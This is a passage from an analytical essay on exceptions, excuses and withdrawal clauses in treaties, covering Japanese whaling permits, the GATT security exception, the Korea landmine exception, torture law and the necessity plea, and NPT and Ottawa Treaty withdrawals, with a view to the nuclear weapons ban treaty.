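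Under this test, the judges compared what Japan said it was trying to learn with what it did. They therefore did not have to decide whether the research was good science or what Japanese officials privately wanted, questions they were badly placed to answer. Selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the programme.

The programme did badly in that comparison. Japan had roughly doubled its target for minke whales, to 850 a year, and added 50 fin and 50 humpback whales, although the research overlapped heavily with the previous programme. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. Japan never caught a humpback, and in one season it caught only 103 minkes, yet it left the objectives and targets unchanged. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's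 objectives. By twelve votes to four, the judges found that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

Japan obeyed the order and caught no whales in the Antarctic the next season. But the judgment applied only to JARPA II, and the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice* stressed that the Court had not ruled out lethal methods as such. In October 2015 Japan told the UN that it no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea. Late that year it started a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. An expert review had concluded that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015).

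The new target was less than half the old one, but actual catches rose. In JARPA II's last four seasons, when protest ships were harassing the fleet, Japan killed between 103 and 267 whales a year in the Antarctic. Under the new programme it killed more than 330 every year.

Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the convention, and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) blamed the commission's refusal to consider sustainable commercial whaling and did not mention the judgment. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which held the permits, says its last Antarctic programme aimed mainly to prepare for future commercial whaling. Research on sustainable catches is still research, and the convention was meant to support a whaling industry as well as protect whales, so this statement is not in itself an admission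 that the research was a pretext. But for three decades the permits also kept ships, crews and a market for the meat in place, preserving what would be called a head start in the case of weapons.

Japan caught fewer whales after it left the International Whaling Commission. Its catch fell from about 640 in its last full year of research permits to about 300 a year from 2020 to 2022, none of them in the Antarctic.

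### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, limits governments' restrictions on imports and the transit of goods. Article XXI, reproduced in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". Governments disagreed for decades about whether the words "which it considers" made the entire clause self-judging, meaning that each government could decide for itself whether its action qualified.

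Governments tested the security exception in trade rules less often than one might expect. In 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war, and it lifted most of the restrictions two years later. The United States imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua in 1985 and agreed to a panel of trade judges only if they did not examine its security justification. No panel interpreted the exception until 2019.

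That case concerned Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security claim, and the United States supported that view. The panel disagreed and held that the clause was "not totally 'self-judging'", in a passage quoted in *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019).

The panel treated whether there was a war or an emergency as a question of fact, which it would answer for itself. The government could then identify its own essential security interests and choose its measures, as long as it acted in good faith and the measures were plausibly connected to those interests. Relations between Russia and Ukraine had plainly been in crisis since 2014, so Russia won. A law journal's note on the case, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, calls this outcome unusual for a trade dispute. The panel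 said it did not need to decide who was responsible for the emergency, so a government can rely on the exception even if it started the crisis.

Later panels used the same approach, with mixed results. In 2020 one accepted most of Saudi Arabia's security defence in a dispute with Qatar, but rejected it for the Saudi refusal to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts, because the refusal had no plausible link to Saudi security. In 2022 panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium, including metal from allies such as Norway, responded to an emergency in international relations. According to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception*, written after the Russian case, governments that relied on the self-judging reading might have to reconsider. The United States kept insisting that no panel may review a security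 claim. It appealed to a tribunal that had stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so the 2022 rulings never took effect.

Governments are understandably tempted to use the clause. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) quotes a remark by the economist Thomas Schelling that "trade policy is national security policy". On that view, almost any tariff could qualify, and the requirement of a real emergency is the main limit on the exception.

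### The Korea exception

The parties to the 1997 landmine treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. The United States joined the negotiations only for the final round, in Oslo. Leklem reported at the time, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, that it wanted permission to keep stockpiling and using the mines in Korea.

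The argument for the exception resembled a last-resort argument. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced an army of a million only 27 miles from Seoul. Mines would slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived. They lay in a marked strip with no villages, so they were not causing the civilian deaths the treaty was meant to prevent.

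The other governments refused because they did not want to open loopholes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*. Analysts told the newspaper that fairness mattered too. The United States also wanted to keep expensive "smart" mines that destroy themselves, and exempting those would have favoured a rich country while poor ones gave up the cheap mines they could make. If the other governments had exempted one border, they would also have found it hard to refuse countries with dangerous borders.

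It isn't certain that the refusal to make an exception for Korea kept the United States out, because Washington had other demands. The Institute for Policy Studies, a critic of the American position, says Washington insisted on five demands as a package, including a nine-year delay and a waiver for systems that mix antitank and antipersonnel mines. Clinton explained his decision by citing the lack of a transition period, which he said the United States needed in Korea among other places, and the ban on American antitank systems. He said he "could never agree" to give up antitank weapons.

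The treaty went ahead without countries responsible for much of the world's mine production. Russia, China, India and Pakistan had not attended the talks, as The Spokesman-Review reported, so an exception for the United States would not have brought them in. More than 160 states joined, though several of Russia's neighbours have recently left.

The United States later gave itself the exception it had failed to obtain. Under a 2014 policy, it would follow the treaty's main prohibitions everywhere except Korea, according to the Stimson Center's *US Announces Important New Landmines Policy*. But a policy is easier to change than a treaty. The Trump administration dropped this one in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022 but agreed in 2024 to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

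### Where the abuse came from

The four exceptions that governments did obtain went wrong in different ways.

| Treaty | Who judged whether the exception applied | Could other states see the conduct? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | Each party | Attacks, usually; stockpiles, poorly | Stockpiles kept for retaliation |
| Biological weapons | Each party | Hardly at all | A secret weapons programme |
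| Whaling | Each party, until the 2014 judgment | Yes, Japan reported its catches | Research that also kept an industry alive |
| GATT | Disputed until 2019, then panels | Yes, trade measures are usually public | Tariffs presented as security measures |

Whaling is the clearest case of an exploitable exception. Better verification would not have helped, because everyone knew how many whales Japan killed. The dispute was over why it killed them, and for 27 years Japan, which issued the permits, decided that question itself. Better inspection might have exposed the biological weapons programme much earlier, but a court with power to interpret "protective" would have had little to examine.

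Letting each government decide whether an exception applied made abuse possible but not common. Governments treated the trade exception as largely self-judging for 70 years but seldom invoked it, probably because each exported goods that others could restrict on the same excuse. Japan faced no such risk, because other countries could not hurt it by issuing their own research permits. The fear of giving rivals an excuse to arm might discourage parties from invoking a self-judging clause in a weapons treaty, but a party that expected its rivals to arm anyway would have little reason to hold back.

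Outside review was of limited help. Japan complied with the judgment but then acted to avoid further judgments on whaling, while the United States disabled the appeal system and kept its tariffs. Review was also slow. Ukraine waited more than two years for a ruling on Russia's restrictions, and Japan's permits were 27 years old when the Court ruled on them. Such delays are tolerable in tariff disputes but do more harm when whales are being killed in the meantime. If a government can build a weapon in a year, a ruling would probably arrive after the weapon was finished.

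There is less evidence about how exceptions affect membership, because the landmine talks are the only case here in which negotiators refused one. The chemical convention has no exception for retaliation or survival, yet nearly every state has joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. Most of their generals had come to think they could do without gas, but American commanders did not think that about mines in Korea. Whether refusing an exception keeps powerful states out therefore seems to depend on how much they still want the weapon. Granting one doesn't guarantee that a state will stay, as Japan's departure shows.

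Five well-known cases cannot show how often exceptions are abused, because lawyers and journalists write about clauses that cause trouble. An exception that nobody misused for 50 years would be unlikely to appear in this list. Also, none of these governments was facing its own destruction when it used a written exception. No state's survival depended on whale meat or Swedish shoes, and the United States could survive without its mines in Korea. The cases are therefore much better evidence about false or inflated claims than about what a desperate state would do.

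## Keeping the ban absolute and excusing the breach afterwards

A treaty can ban something without exception and still allow a breach to be excused afterwards. Anyone who breaks the ban in extreme danger has to answer for it, and others then decide whether to excuse the breach. Lawyers and philosophers have developed this idea mainly in arguments about torture, which international law forbids as completely as the TPNW forbids nuclear weapons. The plea of necessity is a version of the idea that applies to states.

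### Torture and the ticking bomb

Under Article 2 of the UN *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*, adopted in 1984, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture. These circumstances include war, the threat of war, political instability and any other public emergency. The UN Committee against Torture, a group of experts that monitors the convention, calls the ban absolute and non-derogable, meaning no government may suspend it in an emergency.

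The standard challenge to this rule is the ticking bomb scenario. The police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. The bomb will soon kill hundreds of people, he refuses to say where it is, and torture would make him talk. Many people who accept this description conclude that the police may torture him. Kim Lane Scheppele, in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, objects that the example forces people to admit that torture is sometimes legitimate. She argues that once they admit this, the urgency and scale of a war on terrorism tend to lead them to favor torture in real cases.

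The American philosopher Henry Shue conceded in *Torture* (1978) that he could not deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like this one, but he warned that artificial cases make bad ethics. In a later essay, *Torture in Dreamland*, he explained that the case is artificial because it assumes knowledge officials rarely have, such as certainty that they are holding the right man and that he will quickly tell the truth. It also omits the organization that torture requires in practice to train people to do it.

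The missing certainty makes a large difference. Suppose an interrogator is 90 percent sure of each of four things: that there is a bomb, that the prisoner knows where it is, that torture will make him reveal it in time, and that nothing else will. If the four are independent, the chance that all are true is about 66 percent. If he is only 80 percent sure of each, the chance falls to about 41 percent. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved might still choose torture at 41 percent, or at 5 percent. But the people who agreed to torture in the original example were agreeing to a case in which all four things were certain.

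David Luban, an American legal philosopher, argued this point in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005). In his view, anyone who accepts the exception has agreed to bargain over numbers and has no obvious place to stop. If torturing one guilty man to save hundreds is acceptable, someone will ask about a man who is probably guilty, or about his relatives. Luban also argued that a government cannot permit torture only in rare emergencies. It would need interrogators who had practised, doctors to supervise them and lawyers to approve their methods, and these people would come to treat torture as ordinary work.

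In *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), Jeremy Waldron argues that permitting torture would damage law itself. He thinks the ban stands for a wider principle, that the law does not rule people through brutality, and that judges rely on this principle when they decide cases about coerced confessions, police beatings or prison conditions. If the law permitted torture, legal protections in those areas would lose much of their support. *Heaven*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, points out that this is an argument about law and leaves open whether an official willing to risk harming the law might be morally justified in torturing someone, or even obliged to.

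An act can be right even if a rule permitting it would be bad, because people who are mistaken, frightened or lying will also apply the rule, and all of them will prepare to use it. When the Israeli Supreme Court asked human rights groups and former detainees about the ticking-bomb scenario, some rejected torture whatever the consequences. Others thought it might be acceptable in a true emergency but wanted a complete ban because interrogators also used force when there was no bomb.

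Philosophers who agree that torture should be illegal often disagree about whether it is ever morally permissible. An essay in Harvard Magazine treats the moral prohibition as absolute even when torture is the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and accepts that a president who refused would have the deaths on his conscience. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, opposes torture but thinks the case against it cannot plausibly be absolutist. Uwe Steinhoff, a threshold deontologist whose book is discussed in *On the Ethics of Torture* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), defends torture in certain narrow cases of self-defence.

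### Warrants and open disobedience

The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz drew a different conclusion from the ticking bomb case in *Why Terrorism Works* (2002). He expected officials in that position to use torture whatever the law said, so he preferred that they do it openly and with permission. He proposed letting judges issue warrants for non-lethal torture, much as they do for house searches, so that there would be a written record and a named official who was responsible.

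Dershowitz starts from the objection that a ban has no force in an extreme case, and responds by proposing a written exception with advance review by a judge. But the review would probably be weak. The judge would have to decide quickly, after hearing only from the government, on evidence that nobody else could check. Judges would have reason to grant warrants, because they would always be blamed for refusing one hours before an explosion but might never learn that they had granted one wrongly. The government would also have to keep trained interrogators ready to carry out the warrants, which is the permanent practice that Luban feared.

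Gross (2004), in *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?*, proposes what he calls official disobedience. Under this proposal, the law forbids torture in every case. An official who believes that only torture can prevent a catastrophe may decide to break the law, but has to do so openly and without any promise of protection. Society then decides whether to punish the official. Prosecutors can decline to bring charges, a jury can acquit, or the head of state can grant a pardon, but the official may also go to prison. Shue suggested something similar in 1978, comparing the torturer's position to that of a person who commits civil disobedience.

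Gross sees the uncertainty as an advantage. An official who might go to prison has a reason to be very sure that the danger is real and that nothing else will work. A judge's warrant issued beforehand would remove the risk of prison, so Gross prefers approval after the event.

Gross's model depends heavily on officials being open about what they did, but they usually torture people in secret. It also relies on the public to judge well. A frightened public may forgive almost anything done to an unpopular minority. Luck can also distort its judgment, because an interrogator who finds a bomb will look wiser than one who tortures an innocent man, even if both had the same evidence. Gross also expects a conscientious official to risk prison for doing what might be the right thing, which is somewhat unfair, and a reckless official may find that risk easier to take.

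### The Israeli judgment of 1999

Israel's General Security Service, which investigates terrorism, used to interrogate suspects under written directives that allowed physical force. Interrogators violently shook suspects by the upper body, and one man died after being shaken. They also tied suspects for hours to low, tilted chairs, with sacks over their heads and loud music playing. A government commission headed by a retired judge, Moshe Landau, had accepted moderate physical pressure in 1987.

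The government defended the directives with a rule of Israeli criminal law under which a person is not criminally liable for an act immediately necessary to save someone from serious harm, if there was no other way. It argued that if an interrogator commits no crime by using force to find a bomb, his superiors may tell him in advance when and how to use force. The government also pointed to results in the case of one of the men who had petitioned the court. He belonged to a group that bombed a Tel Aviv café, killing three women. After breaking up the group and interrogating its members, the authorities found an identical bomb in his village, and his interrogators maintained that he had revealed other crucial information only under interrogation.

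In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Israel found the directives illegal. They were prepared to assume that an interrogator on trial could plead necessity in a ticking-bomb case. But they described necessity as "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event", which a government cannot turn into general instructions. The defence can spare a person punishment for an act without giving anyone the authority to commit it. The Court said the legislature would have to pass a law to give interrogators that authority.

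Justice Yaakov Kedmi agreed that the directives were illegal but did not think the state should be helpless in ticking-bomb cases. He wanted to suspend the judgment for a year, during which interrogators could use exceptional methods in those cases if the Attorney General explicitly approved. None of the other judges supported this, and the legislature has never passed a law authorizing such methods.

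On paper this is close to Gross's model. But the judges also said that the Attorney General could issue guidelines on when interrogators who claimed necessity would not stand trial. They also assumed that the defence could apply to a bomb set to explode in a few weeks, if the explosion was certain and nothing else would prevent it. An interrogator with that much time can consult superiors and read the guidelines, so his reaction is hardly improvised.

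According to the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel's *Situation Report 2023*, 1,450 complaints about the service's interrogators between 2001 and 2022 led to three criminal investigations and no indictments. Decisions took three years and four months on average. In one case, the official who closed the complaint admitted that it was doubtful whether the necessity defence applied. The committee is a campaign group that helped to bring the 1999 case, but other sources give similar figures. The Jerusalem Post's *Torture or saving lives* reported 1,300 complaints since 2001, a few serious investigations in recent years and no indictments. In a statement published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) in 2026, Alice Jill Edwards, the UN special rapporteur on torture, put the number of complaints against Israeli intelligence services at 1,680, also with no indictments.

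Because complaints are not proof, these figures cannot show how often interrogators used force or how often there was a real bomb. But courts can judge interrogators after the event only if some cases reach them. In *Firas Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to order a criminal investigation requested by a man who said interrogators had tortured him. In November 2025 the UN Committee against Torture objected that Israeli law still let officials escape liability by pleading necessity, and that interrogators could still use undisclosed "special means", as reported in Scoop's *UN Committee Against Torture Publishes Findings On Albania, Argentina, Bahrain And Israel*.

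### The threat to Magnus Gäfgen

A German case came closer to what Gross had in mind, because the official who broke the rule wrote down what he had done. On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, kidnapped and killed Jakob von Metzler, the 11-year-old son of a banker, then demanded a ransom. The police arrested him after he collected the money. They thought the boy might still be alive. On the morning of 1 October Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy head of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain unless he said where the boy was. Gäfgen told them within minutes, and they found the body. Daschner recorded the threat in the police file.

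In December 2004 a Frankfurt court convicted the officer of coercion and Daschner of inciting it. It rejected their plea of necessity because the German constitution makes human dignity inviolable. But it found strong mitigating circumstances, so it gave them only a warning and fines of €3,600 for the officer and €10,800 for Daschner, payable only if they committed another offence. Daschner later became head of a different police department.

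Gäfgen, who was serving a life sentence for murder, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), its 17-judge Grand Chamber considered Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids both torture and inhuman treatment. The judges held that the article allows no exception even when another person's life is at risk. Ast's *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights* notes that this question was controversial in Germany and elsewhere. The judges classified the threat as inhuman treatment, not torture. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment* reports that they also found Gäfgen's trial fair, because the German courts had excluded the confessions that resulted from the threat. The courts had, however, admitted physical evidence that the police found through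 those confessions.

The German courts had already ruled that the threat was unlawful, but a majority of the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had not done enough about it, because it had neither compensated Gäfgen nor adequately punished the policemen. The majority considered the fines almost token and too small to deter others. Some judges dissented on this point, asking what purpose the judgment served when everyone, including the German government, already agreed that the threat was inhuman treatment and Gäfgen would not receive an award. A German court granted him €3,000 in 2011.

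The ruling limits how far a country can forgive its officials for breaking an absolute ban. A court may consider a policeman's motives, but the sentence has to discourage others. The judges did not say what sentence would have been enough. Requiring long prison terms would have left the German courts little room to show mercy to two men who were trying to save a child.

The facts also illustrate Shue's complaint about artificial cases. The police had the right man and the threat made him tell the truth, but the boy was already dead. Because the threat saved nobody, any excuse for it has to depend on what the policemen reasonably believed.

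### The plea of necessity

States can ask for forgiveness more formally. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out when a state that has broken an obligation can avoid responsibility in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has accepted that the main conditions in Article 25, on necessity, reflect customary law.

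Under Article 25, a state may not plead necessity unless it meets every condition. The Commission chose this negative wording because governments had abused the plea. When Germany invaded Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914, for example, its chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law".

The state must first have been protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Its own existence and the natural environment can both count as essential interests. The peril must be objectively established, not merely feared, and the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of it. A distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to arrive.

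Breaking the obligation must also have been the only way to protect that interest. The plea fails if the state had a lawful alternative, even one that was more expensive or less convenient, and the alternatives include help from other states and international organizations. The breach also must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole.

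Even a state that meets these conditions cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation, or if the obligation itself excludes the plea. An obligation can exclude the plea without mentioning necessity. The commentary gives the example of humanitarian rules that states wrote for "abnormal situations of peril". If a government could escape such a rule by showing that it was in peril, the rule would have no purpose.

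Hungary's plea in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case shows how strict these conditions are. In 1977 Hungary agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. In 1989 it stopped work on its part and later claimed that the dams would have damaged the environment and Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice agreed that these were essential interests, but it found the dangers too uncertain and, in some cases, too distant. It also thought that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such as treating the water. Hungary had also helped create the situation by signing the treaty and by asking to speed up the work a few months before stopping it.

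The results are also unpredictable. In late 2001 Argentina's economy collapsed, and the government abandoned the fixed exchange rate between the peso and the dollar and stopped letting gas companies set their prices in dollars. CMS and LG&E, two American investors in those companies, brought separate claims under the investment treaty between the United States and Argentina. The two three-member tribunals reached opposite conclusions about the same crisis, even though one arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both.

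| Question | CMS award (2005) | LG&E decision (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the crisis? | Severe, but short of total collapse | A threat to the state's essential interests |
| Did Argentina have other options? | Yes | No, it needed a broad emergency response |
| Did Argentina contribute to the crisis? | Yes, substantially | The investors had not proved that it did |
| Result | Argentina owed about $133 million | Argentina not liable for a period of almost 17 months |

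The comparison is imperfect because the investment treaty also had a written exception for measures needed to protect public order or essential security. The LG&E tribunal relied mainly on that clause and used Article 25 to support its conclusion, whereas the CMS tribunal treated the two as nearly the same test. In 2007 a committee reviewing the CMS award said that treating them this way was a legal error, although it had no power to overturn the award on that ground. It insisted on the difference between a written exception, which means that there was no breach, and an excuse for a breach. The committee's president was Gilbert Guillaume, who as a judge in 1996 had wanted a clearer right to use nuclear weapons in the last extremity.

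### The invaded state's plea

Suppose that the invaded state breaks the TPNW by building its weapon, survives the war and then pleads necessity. Its survival is clearly an essential interest, and a neighbour's army that has come to kill much of its population is a grave and imminent peril. The plea is harder to sustain if its engineers began work while the neighbour was only hostile. The peril would then count as imminent only if the invasion was already practically certain, which is very hard to show about another government's decision. If they waited until the invasion began, they would have very little time to build the weapon.

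The state would also have to show that its army, its diplomats and the United Nations could not have saved it by lawful means. That may be true in the example, but a government in a real war would find it harder to prove, because people rarely agree on whether a war is lost while it is still being fought.

Building the weapon is easier to excuse than using it, because it does less harm to others. If the state builds one bomb and never uses it, the other parties to the treaty suffer mainly from a weaker ban and perhaps from a neighbour that wants its own bomb. If the state sets off the bomb, fallout may reach them and other nuclear powers may join the war.

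But the plea probably fails even for building the weapon, because the TPNW seems to exclude it. Article 17 already provides for threats to a party's supreme interests by giving it a delayed right to withdraw, and it would be odd if a state could avoid that delay by building the weapon at once and pleading necessity. The states that wrote the treaty had also refused an exception for survival. The treaty does not mention necessity, and if the words "never under any circumstances" stood alone, a lawyer for the invaded state could fairly argue that they define what is forbidden without settling what happens after a breach.

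Self-defence is no better as an excuse. Under Article 21 of the International Law Commission's articles, a lawful act of self-defence is not wrongful, but this does not cover "obligations of total restraint", a phrase the World Court used in 1996. The Commission explains that an obligation is of this kind if states meant it as a definitive limit even during armed conflict. Its example is a treaty against altering the environment as a weapon of war, and the TPNW fits the description at least as well. Article 21 also deals mainly with what a defender may do to its attacker, but the invaded state made its promise to the other treaty parties, which have not attacked it.

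Article 26 rules out every excuse for breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The Commission's examples include the bans on genocide, crimes against humanity and torture, so a state cannot plead necessity for torture, even if one of its interrogators escapes punishment in a domestic court. The ban on possessing nuclear weapons probably doesn't have this status, since the nuclear powers reject it. But the Commission's 2022 list of peremptory norms includes the basic rules of humanitarian law. Destroying a city to frighten the invader into surrender would break those rules, so the state responsible would have no excuse.

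If a tribunal accepted the plea of necessity, the plea would excuse the breach only while the danger lasted. The state would then have to obey the treaty again and give up its bomb. It might also owe compensation to countries that its actions had harmed. Unlike an interrogation, which ends when the prisoner talks, a bomb remains after the invader has left, and the government will say that the invader could return.

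There may be no tribunal to hear the plea. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and the TPNW leaves the parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. In practice, other governments would judge the state by choosing whether to sanction it, aid it or do nothing. Its allies would probably be more forgiving than its rivals, whether or not the breach met the conditions in Article 25.

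### Whether expected forgiveness is an exception

If people who break a rule can count on forgiveness, the rule has an unwritten exception. An Israeli interrogator who knew that more than a thousand complaints had produced no indictment could reasonably ignore the risk of prison. Daschner had to take that risk seriously, because he faced more than two years of investigation and a public trial without knowing how they would end.

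A country that faced only genuine emergencies might rightly forgive everyone, so a low rate of punishment is not necessarily a fault. It matters more how the chance of forgiveness in a genuine emergency compares with the chance in a false one. The ban deters nobody if forgiveness is almost certain in both cases, and the promise of mercy is empty if the chance is close to zero in both. Gross's model works only if the people who judge can tell genuine emergencies from false ones, which requires evidence, independence and time. Most of the Israeli complaints ended with officials who did not put the evidence before a court.

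Unlike a written exception, even generous forgiveness gives nobody a right to prepare openly for a breach. Under the Geneva Protocol's reservations, armies could keep gas in case they had to retaliate, but a party to the TPNW cannot lawfully stockpile uranium for a bomb in the hope of being excused later. The Israeli judges made a similar distinction when they refused to let the security service turn a defence into standing instructions. For a weapon that takes years to develop, this is probably the best argument for preferring an excuse to a written exception. But an excuse, like permission to start development in an emergency, mainly helps states that already have a head start.

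Forgiveness can also become a rule over time. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British territorial waters and spilled large amounts of oil. When other methods failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, and no other country protested. States later agreed a convention on when a country may intervene in such cases. Few people would object to such a rule for oil spills. But if the other parties to the TPNW forgave the first state that built a bomb during an invasion, the next government that felt threatened could expect to be forgiven too, and could start building a bomb before anyone had invaded it.

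## Withdrawal and suspension in place of an exception

A state can leave a treaty instead of breaking its ban and hoping for forgiveness. For a government that fears an attack, a withdrawal clause works like a delayed exception, but a broader one, because the state remains free of the ban after the danger has passed.

### The terms of leaving

Drafters decide how much notice a departing state must give, what reasons it must offer and whether it may leave during a war. The notice period gives the other parties time to persuade the state to stay or to prepare for its departure.

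| Treaty | Notice | Reasons required | Leaving during a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty (1963) | 3 months | Extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | No special rule |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | The same, with a written statement of the events | No special rule |
| Landmine treaty (1997) | 6 months | A full explanation, but no required ground | No effect until the war ends |
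| TPNW (2017) | 12 months | Extraordinary events, with a written statement | No effect while the party is at war |

None of these treaties lets other parties veto a withdrawal, although they can dispute the departing state's reasons. The UN Security Council can act if it considers the withdrawal a threat to peace, but any permanent member can block that action. The landmine treaty allows an even wider range of reasons, so a party could lawfully leave because of the low cost of mines, for example.

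The bar on leaving during war comes from humanitarian law. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, a party may leave with a year's notice, but if it is at war when it gives notice, it remains bound until peace. Under the landmine treaty and the TPNW, a party remains bound if it is at war when the notice period ends, even if it was attacked only after giving notice.

### From the test ban to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

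The wording about supreme interests began as a compromise in the 1963 test-ban treaty. American negotiators wanted a right to leave in case a country outside the treaty, above all China, began testing. Soviet negotiators thought a sovereign state could leave any treaty, even one with no article allowing it. The compromise referred to each party's "national sovereignty" and to unspecified "extraordinary events". China tested its first bomb in October 1964, close to the case the Americans had in mind, but no party left the treaty.

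The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) copied the clause into Article X in 1968 with two additions. A departing state must also notify the Security Council and describe the events that threaten its interests. A government with a weak case would at least have to state it publicly, and the Council would have three months to respond.

In practice, "supreme interests" has covered threats much less serious than a threat to a state's survival. In December 2001 the United States used the same wording to leave a 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. It cited the dangers from terrorists and from states seeking weapons of mass destruction, which were real but did not threaten the United States with destruction.

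### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began inspections there only in 1992. The inspectors found signs that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It blamed a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the agency of bias. The United States, Britain and Russia publicly questioned whether these reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject.

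On 11 June 1993, a day before the notice would have taken effect, North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States. The next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The notice period gave diplomats time to reach an agreement, but it also let North Korea use the threat of withdrawal to bargain.

That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and on 10 January 2003 announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. It also said its nuclear activities would, for now, serve only peaceful purposes such as generating electricity.

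Many governments rejected this calculation, but even a new notice period would have ended in April. The Security Council discussed the withdrawal that month but took no action, and the other parties to the NPT have never formally decided whether North Korea left. After North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal.

North Korea probably wanted the option of a weapon before the events it cited in 1993, since the evidence of undeclared plutonium predates them. Its leaders could still say that they had reason to fear for their government, because the United States invaded Iraq ten weeks after the second withdrawal notice. The case also shows that a withdrawal clause favours a state with a head start, because members may build reactors and train engineers for peaceful purposes and keep both when they leave.

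Most proposals to discourage withdrawal would reduce that head start without removing the right to leave. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. It also encouraged countries that export nuclear technology to reserve a right to demand its return. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, wanted the Council to decide in advance that a state leaving after it had broken its inspection agreement would have to keep its facilities under inspection. A general rule might be easier to agree on before a case arose involving a permanent member's ally. Many non-aligned countries have resisted such plans as an attempt to rewrite Article X, and the Council hasn't adopted Goldschmidt's rule.

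### Five states leave the landmine treaty

These measures would do little about landmines, which a country can make without imported reactors or rare materials. No state left the landmine treaty in its first 26 years. Lithuania set the precedent in 2024, when it decided to leave a related treaty, the ban on cluster munitions. Responsible Statecraft's *What use is a mine ban treaty if signers at war change* argues that the muted reaction of Lithuania's allies showed other governments that leaving would have few consequences for them.

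Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Ottawa Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December and Finland's on 10 January 2026. Poland's took effect on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

All five cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (UN News, 2025). In its letter to the Security Council, Lithuania pointed out that Russia had used mines extensively in Ukraine even though Ukraine belonged to the treaty (United Nations, 2025). Lithuania promised to keep obeying humanitarian law, including an older convention that restricts some conventional weapons but does not ban all antipersonnel mines. None of the five was at war, so their reasons concerned a possible future invasion.

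The November 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found that Poland, one of the five, intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish officials have raised the possibility of laying the mines along the border and exporting them to allies. Production could begin by the end of 2026, according to a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

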